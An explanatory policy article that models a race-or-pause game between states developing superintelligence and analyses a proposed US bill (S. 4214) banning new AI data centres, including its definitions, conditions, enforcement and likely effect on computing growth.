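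The argument also assumes that whoever builds a superintelligence will control it. If nobody can, winning the race is no advantage. Roussel and colleagues analyse the contest as a game between two states that can each race or pause, where racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe for everyone. In a simplified version, the states are equally strong, a state that races alone always wins, and if both race, each has a separate 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −C.

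- If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C, so pausing is better when C is above 2.3.
- If the rival races, pausing is worth −0.15C and racing is worth about 0.36 − 0.28C, so pausing is better when C is above 2.8.

If human extinction is between 2.3 and 2.8 times as bad as winning is good, each state does best by copying the other, so the outcome depends on trust. Above 2.8, each should pause whatever the other does. Hardly anyone would put the ratio below three, so this seems to make a strong case for stopping.

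But governments act on the danger they perceive. If a leader thinks racing carries a 1.5% risk rather than 15%, pausing alongside a rival becomes worthwhile only when C is above about 32. Roussel and colleagues accept that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, though they think it is growing as fear of AI spreads. Two of them, including Aguirre, work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. Their model shows that selfishness alone doesn't make a race inevitable. A government that believed the warnings could stop out of self-interest, so diplomats who can't create trust might still make progress by sharing evidence of the danger.

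### A moratorium on data centres

Data centres are a hard case because a ban on building them is easy to check but has little to do with what people run in them. Bernie Sanders introduced such a ban in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) would stop companies from building new AI data centres or upgrading existing ones.

A site counts as an AI data centre if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. It also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling for its components or the equipment to supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. This second test applies whether or not the site is used for AI. A liquid-cooled supercomputer for climate research would meet it if it could draw more than 20 megawatts, as the largest ones in national laboratories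 do. The bill has no exemption for science or medicine.

The moratorium would last until Congress expressly ended it and passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release. Those laws would also have to prevent AI from displacing workers, share the industry's wealth with the public, and ensure that new data centres did not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. Local communities would get a veto, and the data centres would have to create union jobs. Only the product approval requirement deals directly with dangerous AI. If Congress agreed on every safety measure but not on how to share the wealth, the moratorium would continue.

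Inspectors would find most violations easily, since a 20-megawatt building site is hard to hide. Upgrades are harder to spot because a company could replace chips with better ones inside a finished building, so the bill lets the energy secretary demand records and send inspectors.

A hardware freeze would affect dangerous AI indirectly, because companies could keep training models in their existing data centres, including models that might help build a superintelligence. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* reports that the computing power used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, or quadrupled each year. If better algorithms also triple what developers can do with the same chips each year, effective computing power grows 12-fold a year. With hardware frozen, it would only triple each year, so a gain that used to take one year would take about two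 years and three months. This is close to Buterin's guess that existing data centres could do in four years what bigger ones would do in two.

Slower hardware might also slow the discovery of better algorithms, because researchers need computing power for experiments. Companies could offset some of the delay by moving chips from serving customers to research. Hospitals and small businesses would then pay more for ordinary AI services while frontier research continued, the opposite of what a targeted safety limit should do.

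To deal with foreign rivals, the bill would also ban exports of chips and other computer hardware for AI data centres to any country without laws comparable to those it demands from Congress. Read literally, those laws would have to cover electricity bills and union labour as well as safety, so close allies could lose access to American chips. The ban would make it hard for companies to move construction abroad, but China makes some of its own chips and could keep building. A long moratorium would probably shrink the American lead, though a short one might have little effect.

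A construction ban is attractive because it is easy to check, but a government could also make checking easy without one. It could require every large data centre to register and report its biggest training runs, which would stop no harmless computing and would make a later halt much easier to enforce. S. 4214 requires quarterly reports on each AI data centre's water use, noise, wages and cooling chemicals, among other things, but not on which models the owner trains there.
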